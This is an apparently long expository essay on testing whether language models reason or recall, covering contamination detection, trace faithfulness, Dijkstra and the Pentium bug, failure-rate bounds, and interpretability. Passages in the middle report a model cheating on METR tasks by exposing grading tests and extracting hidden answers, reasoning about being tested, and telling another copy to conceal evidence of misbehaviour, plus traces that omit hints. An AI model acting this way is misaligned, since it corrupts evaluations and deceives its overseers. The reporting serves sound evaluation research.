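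The method may also miss contamination. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had built by further training Qwen models, one of which had produced the 54.6% figure. Each reproduced an ending that models from other families couldn't on at most 3.4% of the MATH problems. The two models may have lost the wording but kept the benefit of having seen the problems, though Anand says the result is consistent with a missed detection and doesn't prove one.

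Other methods measure the probability a model assigns to the test text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), these methods work well on verbatim copies and less well on paraphrases. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models and got correct results in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. In a first set of 32 cases with known answers, one method was right 28 times, but it requires a comparison dataset that the model has never seen and that closely resembles the suspect one. If the two datasets differ in style, the method can wrongly indicate that the model has seen the suspect one. Another method classified every dataset as contaminated, so it was right exactly half the time.

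Newer detectors may be much better. The one in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) recognised 116 of 129 datasets that the models had seen and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they hadn't. A negative result from it is therefore about nine times as likely for an unseen dataset as for a seen one:

(170/179) / (13/129) ≈ 9.4

Among the older methods in the same comparison that need only the model's output, the best recognised 51 of the 129. A negative result from it is only about 1.6 times as likely for an unseen dataset as for a seen one, so it hardly changes the odds that the dataset was unseen.

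Reasoning models are harder to audit for contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points more than clean training did. The best detector had an 89% chance of giving a seen question a higher contamination score than an unseen one, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the model on other questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The detectors became less accurate, but the model still averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for one that had clean training at both stages. When they contaminated an advanced reasoning model as the last step of its training, most detectors did little better than chance. The model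 had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so confidence no longer distinguished seen questions from unseen ones.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tries to detect hidden contamination by cutting off the reasoning trace, presumably because a model that has stored the answer depends less on the steps. On one deliberately contaminated model, the method needed about 200 to 500 items to give a clear result from accuracy alone, and fewer when the auditor could see the model's probabilities. A test on one model can't show how often the method would miss contamination in others.

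A detector may also find nothing because the test is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest contaminated share that an audit would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for unseen items. If e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 500 items, the smallest detectable share of seen items is about 22%, so the audit would probably miss contamination if the model had seen a tenth of the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small audits, so it is only a rough guide. An auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" should still state the smallest share the method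 could have detected.

### Private, recent and unsolved problems

Since detection is unreliable, many testers try to prevent contamination instead. They can keep the items private, write them after the model's training has ended, or use problems that nobody has solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research whose proofs they have never published. The contributors know that each problem can be solved, and a model can't have read their solution. In the second round, 7 of the 10 problems had at least one AI answer that received a passing grade. But outsiders can't inspect private problems before the test, so they have to trust the answer key. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the problems to its developer, who may keep a copy, so they may not stay private for the next model. Marking also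 requires many experts. The project used thirty referees for 39 submissions.

New test items take less work, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. If an item was published after training ended, the system can't have copied it from the official source, but the problem may already have existed elsewhere. Anand notes that similar versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition were online before the contest. New items also don't prevent the muscle memory that Spiesberger and colleagues measured.

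Open research problems are the strongest protection against copying, but they measure a narrow and very high level of ability, so failing them is little evidence about ordinary reasoning. They also get solved over time. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published training cutoff later than June, before any of the problems were solved. Later models may have been trained on the solutions, so Epoch AI suggests comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training ended.

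### Clever Hans and other shortcuts

A model can get the right answer to a problem it has never seen without having the ability the tester has in mind. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Observers found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. He had been reacting to small movements that people made without noticing when he reached the right number, which more questions from people who knew the answers would not have revealed.

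Software tasks also give language models cues. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Without a check for cheating, these successes would have looked like ordinary programming.

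METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
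| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is appropriate for testing whether the model completes the tasks within the rules, but a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can pass by any means, which isn't the ability the tasks were meant to test. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

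The same data can therefore support very different claims about the model, so a tester should decide how to count shortcuts before seeing the results. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, which makes the results weaker evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use.

### The reasoning trace as evidence

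The same answer can come from calculation, recall or a shortcut, so Nwadike and colleagues want testers to grade the steps as well as the answer. They compare a model that doesn't show its steps to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could still have reasoned without his speech device, though nobody could have followed his reasoning. Outsiders usually can't examine a commercial model's internal states, but they can check the steps it writes out if the developer makes them visible.

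Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a trace's validity from its faithfulness. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. A trace can have one property without the other, since a model may rely on a mistaken step or write a sound justification for an answer it reached another way.

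One proposed measure of validity, the step validity rate, is the share of correct steps in each trace, averaged over all traces. Another, the verified solution rate, is the share of traces in which every step is correct. If one trace has two correct steps out of two and another has three out of four, the step validity rate is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 87.5%, but the verified solution rate is only 50%. The stricter measure suits claims that a model can produce a complete solution, because one wrong step can invalidate it.

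One suggested test of faithfulness is to change a step in the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In the Natalia problem, a tester could replace the May figure of 24 with 26 and let the model continue. If it writes 74, the answer depends on that step. If it still writes 72, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed and corrected the mistake, as a competent solver would. The tester would have to read the continuation to tell which happened.

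The best-known evidence that reasoning traces can be unfaithful comes from planted hints. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The comparison shows that the hint changed the answer, so the traces that didn't mention it left out part of the reason for the answer.

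Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much this undermines traces. Nwadike and colleagues cite a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that such tests conflate a hint's influence on the answer with its mention in the explanation. A hint could affect which steps the model writes, and those steps could then produce the answer, without the model ever naming the hint. Measured faithfulness also rises when testers sample more traces. The reply is reasonable, but testers still can't treat traces as complete records or conclude that a model didn't use a hint because its trace doesn't mention it.

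A valid trace can support a claim about reasoning even if it is unfaithful. Suppose a model proves a new theorem and a proof checker accepts every step. The model couldn't have produced the proof just by recalling the final answer, because it also needed a chain of correct steps that nobody had written before. The proof is therefore evidence against recall, whether or not the internal computation followed the same order. It doesn't establish what that computation was, just as a published proof seldom records how the mathematician found it. The evidence is much weaker on a familiar problem, because the model could have stored the steps along with the answer.

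Traces can also expose misconduct, as long as developers don't train models to make their traces look good. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces, and METR approves of the company's decision not to train against them, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Even so, the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if later models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may only have become better at avoiding detection.

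## Why tests cannot cover every case and how known structure replaces them

A reasoning trace is an output, like the answer that follows it, and a tester can check only a minute share of a system's possible outputs. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, showed that full coverage is hopeless even for a much simpler machine. In *On the reliability of programs*, he describes a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers (a bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1). Each number has 2²⁷ possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ a second, trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years. He repeats the example in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) with a somewhat faster multiplier, which would take more than 10,000 years.

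Faster hardware has not made exhaustive testing practical, because today's processors also multiply larger numbers. At a billion multiplications a second, a processor would get through Dijkstra's cases in about seven months, but all 2¹²⁸ cases for 64-bit numbers would take about 10²² years.

The multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but Dijkstra argues that all of them have to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need. A programmer who writes "the product of x and y" relies on all of them.

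If we treat a machine as a black box and look only at its inputs and outputs, all we can do is test it, and a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concludes that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, and that establishing correctness requires using the machine's internal structure.

### How eight cases can cover 2⁵⁴ sums

An adder for two 27-bit numbers also has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, but a simple design makes nearly all the tests unnecessary. It works like addition on paper, with one stage for each column. A stage receives one bit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the column to its right. It writes a sum bit s and passes a carry c′ to the left. The stage is correct if

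a + b + c = s + 2c′

Three bits have only eight combinations, so a tester can try them all. In Natalia's sum, 48 + 24, both numbers have a 1 in the column for 16s, so that stage should write 0 and carry 1. The column for 32s has a 1 from the 48 and a 1 from the carry, so its stage should do the same. This carry puts a 1 in the column for 64s, and 64 plus the 8 from the 24 makes 72.

Mathematical induction, which Dijkstra recommends for reasoning about repeated steps, extends the eight checks to every sum. The first stage receives a carry of 0, which is right because no column comes before it. If a stage receives the right carry, the eight checks guarantee that it writes the right bit and passes the right carry to the next stage. The same reasoning applies at every stage up to the 27th, whatever the two numbers are.

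The argument needs several premises:

1. All 27 stages are identical.
2. What a stage does depends only on its three inputs, and not on earlier sums, neighbouring stages or the temperature.
3. Each stage's carry goes to the next stage, and the first stage receives 0.
4. The machine keeps the last carry, and it reads the result only after every carry has arrived.
5. The tester's eight reference answers are right.

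A tester can check some of these premises with few tests. Someone who doubts that the stages are identical can test each one separately, which takes 27 × 8 = 216 checks. Adding 1 to 134,217,727, which is 27 ones in binary, sends a carry through every stage, so it will expose a connection that fails to pass the carry on. The second premise is harder to check. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), some of Intel's 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly, but only at particular temperatures, voltages and clock speeds.

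Correct sums alone could never provide the same assurance. A device might add every pair of numbers correctly except one, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss that pair. The premises rule out such a device, because a stage that goes wrong on one pair goes wrong on every pair that gives it the same three bits. About an eighth of all sums would then be wrong, and a few dozen tests would probably reveal the fault.

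Few machines are as regular as this adder. Dijkstra admits that reasoning about internal structure often becomes excessive, and that bugs remain as a result. He therefore wants programmers to design programs so that the argument for their correctness stays short, rather than write the program first and look for an argument afterwards.

### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes divided incorrectly, although its designers knew exactly what method it used. The error came from a false premise and cost Intel $475 million in 1994.

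The Pentium divides in base 4 and produces one digit of the answer at a time, much like long division on paper. If p is what remains to be divided, d is the divisor and q is the next digit, each step computes

new p = 4(p − qd)

The digit q can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large, just as 29 can be written as 3 tens minus 1. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, proves by induction that the answer is correct as long as the size of p never exceeds 8d/3.

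The chip looks up q in a table of 2,048 cells, using the leading bits of p and d. Suppose p is just below 8d/3. The correct digit is 2, which makes the new p again just below 8d/3. But five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0. If the chip reads one of them, the new p is about ten times d, and the division can't recover.

The proof resembles the one for the adder, but it falsely assumed that every table cell the chip could reach held a valid digit. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries. *Intel's $475 million error*, which reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, disputes this. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, exactly where a wrong formula for the table's upper boundary would leave gaps. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected a mistake of this kind.

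A test can easily miss the five bad cells out of 2,048, because the chip rarely reaches them. Edelman shows that it can enter a bad cell only from the cell just below, and only when the divisor has a run of six ones in a particular place. About one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong at double precision, the usual format for scientific work. By Pratt's estimate, that is one error in 75 minutes of continuous division.

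A billion random divisions would therefore have had only about a one in ten chance of revealing the fault. Engineers also do much of their testing on simulations, which run far more slowly than the finished chip. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues estimate in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that all the simulation of a later Intel processor before manufacture amounted to no more than a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

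Random testing works better once the chip exists. Intel found the fault in its own tests in May 1994, and the mathematician Thomas Nicely found it independently that autumn while calculating with prime numbers. *Undocumented Corner*, a magazine column, reports that Andreas Kaiser then had a Pentium calculate the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers and found 23 failures.

Pratt draws two lessons from the case. Testers try to exercise every part of a design, but they don't write tests for table cells they believe the chip can't reach. A hand-checked proof can also do harm, because people who trust it see little value in checking further.

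Neither lesson is a reason to avoid using structure. Edelman mentions a program by Bryant that examines the table itself and verifies that each digit keeps p within its limits. Such a check would have exposed the false premise without running any divisions. Intel's repair made the premise unnecessary by putting a 2 in every unused cell of that part of the table, so it no longer matters which of those cells the chip can reach.

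The engineer Tim Coe also reconstructed the chip's division method from a list of wrong quotients. His model predicted most of the known errors and led him to larger ones, such as the one in 4,195,835/3,145,727, which the Pentium gets wrong by about one part in 16,000. He would have learned much less from correct quotients, because in parts of the table either of two digits leads to the correct answer.

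Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work at Intel, say that proofs about arithmetic circuits have been a priority there since this fault. For the Core i7 processor, Kaivola and colleagues used proofs as the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations, and dropped the usual random tests aimed at covering every interesting scenario. A single instruction in that part can have 2¹⁶⁰ different inputs, too many to test them all. The work took about twenty person-years.

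Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other major part of the processor at that stage. One got through because the specification was incomplete, and another because the engineers hadn't yet done the proof for that piece of logic. In the third, the circuit correctly followed an agreed protocol for working with another part of the chip, but the protocol gave the wrong result. The team also turned the assumptions behind its proofs into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, which led to many corrections. Tests were still useful for finding false assumptions, even where they couldn't establish the conclusion.

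### What a sample can establish

A tester who knows nothing about a system's structure can still put a limit on how often it fails. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million tests with no failures.

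The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule works as well for a language model as for an adder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10³⁴ would remain, and real prompts are often much longer. A tester can't try them all, but can still show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of the prompts in some defined population.

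The bound holds only if the tests are independent. If 300 variants come from 30 templates, they may count as only 30 tests, in which case the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Tests of ordinary software can also be correlated, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) develops cautious reliability estimates for that case.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Pratt measured very different error rates for the same faulty chip depending on where its input numbers came from.

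| Source of the numbers | Rate of division errors |
|---|---|
| Random double-precision pairs | 1 in 9 billion |
| Random chains of arithmetic that start from 1 | 1 in 4 million |
| Whole numbers up to 100, each reduced by a millionth | 1 in 400 |

The last row counts only errors of at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999/14.999999 should be 0.33333329, but the Pentium gives 0.333329. A tester who tried a million random pairs would almost certainly see no failures and could report a failure rate below 3 in a million. For someone dividing numbers like those in the last row, the true rate is about 800 times higher than that.

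Intel and IBM argued publicly over the same question. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, which implies about a thousand random divisions a day. IBM, which sold a competing processor, said it could happen every few days. The estimates for the same fault differed because the companies made different assumptions about what people divide. Such assumptions are harder to defend for language models, because people keep finding new uses for them and some deliberately look for prompts that make them fail.

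Sampling takes too long to measure very low failure rates, even when the inputs are well understood. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so a single copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce the first failure.

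Having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote could get around this if the versions failed independently. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand cases would then fail together only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish this independence at the failure rates that matter. The same objection applies to trusting an answer because two language models agree on it.

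### Guarantee, bound or search

A structural argument and a random sample support different conclusions. Testers often take a third approach and look for failures where they expect them. William Kahan's program for testing division, which Edelman describes, picks numbers at and near the boundaries between regions of the table, because errors are most likely there.

| Method | What it can establish | What it depends on |
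|---|---|---|
| Argument from structure | A guarantee for every case | The truth of every premise |
| Random sample | A bound on the failure rate | Independent tests, drawn like the inputs in use |
| Targeted search | A counterexample, if it finds one | A good idea of where failures would be |

A targeted search finds rare faults far more efficiently than a random sample, but the tester can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because they didn't draw the cases at random. The value of that result depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. The sums in base 9 were a targeted search of cases that a model relying on recall should get wrong.

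No feasible number of tests can guarantee that a language model always reasons correctly. Only the claim that it always does needs such a guarantee, and people who believe that models reason seldom have to defend that claim, since humans reason and still make mistakes. To show that a model is reliable, a bound on its failure rate is enough.

To support the claim that a model reasons rather than recalls, a tester should combine a targeted search with a random sample. The search finds a kind of problem on which recall would fail, and a random sample of such problems measures how often the model succeeds. The 3/n rule applies only if the model has no failures in the sample, but standard statistics give a similar bound when there are a few.

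Even a guarantee of correct answers wouldn't settle whether a system reasons. The 27-bit adder gets every sum right, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons. Knowing a system's structure helps us judge claims about process because it lets us identify the computation behind the answers. The adder's designers chose that computation, but a language model's developers choose only its general layout, and training sets the numbers that determine what each part does.

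## What is known about the workings of trained networks

People who disagree about whether anyone knows how language models work often mean different kinds of knowledge. A model's builders know its architecture and training procedure because they wrote them. They can also inspect every weight, the numbers that training produced. But nobody chose the algorithm that the weights carry out, so researchers have to discover it.

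Keller and Eisenmann explain the gap with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that run the procedure. Engineers understand the chips that run a language model, and its program is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. Developers wrote the training objective, but an account of the procedure is missing. Someone with full access to a model could follow every multiplication between the Natalia problem and the answer 72 and still not know whether the model had halved 48 or matched the text to a stored solution.

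### What the architecture alone can prove

Knowing the architecture is enough to refute some claims without a test. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. They showed that a circuit of threshold gates can imitate any such transformer using a fixed number of layers, although the number of gates may grow with the input. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at most three" gate outputs 0 for 110011, because four of the inputs are 1. Complexity theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

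Some simple problems probably lie outside TC⁰. In one, a ball is hidden under one of five cups in a row, and the solver reads a list of swaps and has to say where the ball ends up. This is an example of state tracking, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives following a chess game as another. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as theorists generally believe but nobody has proved, then no circuit family of fixed depth can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, and neither can a transformer in a single pass.

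The claim "this transformer can follow any number of swaps in one pass" is therefore false if the conjecture holds. The proof covers every setting of the weights, including those of models that nobody has trained yet, which no amount of testing could do. It assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, but the limit is generous, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. The architecture matters more because hybrid models, which combine transformer layers with recurrent ones, can represent state tracking, according to *Olmo Hybrid*. An outsider who doesn't know a model's design therefore can't be sure that the proof applies to it.

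The proof doesn't give the length at which a model must start to fail, so we can conclude little from it about ordinary inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated lengths that a transformer can handle in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. The first column of figures covers problems like the one with the cups, and the second covers the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

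| Layers | Length of sequence | Points in a network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion |

Every four extra layers double the length of the sequence a model can track, so a modern model has enough depth for any list of swaps a person is likely to type. If an 80-layer model loses track of the ball after 20 swaps, the fixed-depth limit isn't the reason. The theory shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them, although in the experiments the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theory.

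People are poor judges of which tasks need many steps. We add long numbers column by column, but addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so a shallow circuit can do them with a different method.

Intermediate steps lift the limit, because a model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to handle one swap per pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can solve the cup problem. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results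 place transformers without intermediate steps inside TC⁰, and that the steps take them beyond it.

Nwadike and colleagues use the fixed-depth limit to argue that reasoning, by which they mean a search, needs written steps. The argument holds for searches of unbounded length. But a benchmark question may need a search of only three or four steps, which could fit inside a single pass, so the limit doesn't rule out reasoning within a pass. Finding out what happens inside a pass requires studying the weights.

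### A network that adds on a circle

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Its most complete success is the analysis of a small transformer that adds modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had one layer with 512 neurons, and nobody gave it the rule. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

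Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats addition as rotation. On a dial with 113 marks, turning 55 marks and then 71 more makes one full turn and ends at mark 13. The network uses several dials that turn at different speeds:

1. It converts each input a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.
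2. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. It adds the results for the five frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

For 55 + 71 and the candidate answer 13, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. All five cosines therefore equal 1, and the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.

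One frequency would not be enough to distinguish the correct answer, 13, from every wrong candidate. At k = 14, the wrong candidate 21 has a cosine of 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1, but at k = 35 its cosine is −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Much of the evidence comes from the network's weights and its neurons' activity. The part of the network that encodes the inputs has substantial components at only six frequencies, whereas nothing about a table of memorized sums would favour particular frequencies. The weights that connect the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at the five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along the corresponding directions.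 A simple formula in a single frequency also describes 433 of the 512 neurons well.

These observations show that the network contains the right quantities, but not that it uses them. For example, the sixth frequency is present in the encoding of the inputs, but the later parts of the network make little use of it.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing an internal state, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the answer changes as it should under the proposed mechanism. If the network adds by rotation, deleting a key frequency should seriously harm its performance, while deleting the others should not. If it relies on memorized sums, their traces should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few should have little effect.

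Nanda and colleagues measured the damage by the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right answer more probability. Deleting any one key frequency from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions for the key cosines and sines from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

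The network is small enough to run on all 12,769 pairs, so researchers can check every answer without knowing its algorithm. The analysis shows how the network computes those answers, which correct answers alone don't show. It also shows that the rotation mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy improved abruptly only afterwards, as training removed the memorized sums. Testing only the answers to unseen pairs while the mechanism was forming would have revealed hardly any sign of it.

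Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a general one that achieves the same results with smaller weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this account predicted two further effects, which experiments then confirmed. Lakatos would have called the account progressive for this reason. One of the effects was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorizing after further training on too little data.

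Even an analysis this complete doesn't settle what to call the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding". Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as a special case of what they call comprehension and warn against confusing it with reasoning. By their definition, the network doesn't reason, because its steps never change, as with the recipe for adding fractions. Both descriptions are consistent with every measurement that Nanda and colleagues made.

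The original analysis also did not explain how the neurons did the multiplication, only what went into them and what came out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, for a related family of networks that add modulo 59. They found that each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate an integral whose value is the cosine the network needs. They used this description to calculate a limit on the neurons' error without running the network on every pair of inputs.

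### Proofs that use the mechanism

Yip and colleagues took their standard of success from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The standard is that researchers who understand how a network works should be able to prove it is accurate with less work than trying every input. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

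In a transformer, a step called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it, so the largest gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

The first proof in the table treats the network as a black box and runs it on every input. Each later proof uses more of the network's mechanism.

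| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention mixes the numbers in proportion. Take the input 10, 20, 50, 30. With 50 and the final 30 fixed, if the network picks out 50 when the other two numbers are both 10 and when they are both 20, it must also do so when they are 10 and 20. The proof therefore checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million, and the reduction grows with the length of the input. The formulas for the amount of computation imply that going from four numbers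 to ten multiplies it by about 170 billion for the first proof but only about six for the second.

A proof that saves work gives a weaker guarantee, because it replaces some part of the network with a simpler approximation and assumes that the error always does the most harm possible. The proofs in the last two rows differ only in how they do this. Suppose two parts of the network depend on the same number. The cruder proof takes the worst case for each part separately, even if one occurs when the number is 5 and the other when it is 60, which can't both happen. The better proof moves most of the shared effect into one part before taking the worst cases, which doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of work.

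Testing a random sample of inputs would give more information about accuracy than these short proofs do. With 10,000 random inputs, a tester could very probably show, at 95% confidence, that accuracy is above 99%. The proofs are more useful as a measure of understanding. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length and found that the guarantee was tighter when the simplified description was closer to the real network. A description that sounds right but doesn't match the network would give a poor guarantee or none.

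Accumulating errors kept the method from going further. One of the network's tables of weights is the product of four smaller ones. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product with little error, but when they approximated the smaller tables separately, the worst-case errors combined into a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. Dijkstra's argument about the adder avoids this problem because the adder's stages are designed to be exactly identical. Descriptions of a trained network are only approximately true, and large models have dozens of layers in which the errors can grow.

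### Inside large language models

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as the network that adds modulo 113. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce part of the model's internal activity using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units, called features, are easier to label than neurons because each tends to respond to one recognizable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers then trace how active features influence one another and the model's answer.

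*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), is the best-known study of this kind and examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. Prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. It could have used a stored link between the two cities, or worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital. The team found features for Texas that were active at an intermediate step and contributed to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, its answer should not have changed.

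The intervention is therefore good evidence of an intermediate step that the model never wrote down. The same analysis found a more direct path within the model from "Dallas" to "Austin". Both processes can contribute to one answer, which fits the earlier evidence that GPT-4 partly reasoned and partly recited when doing base-9 arithmetic.

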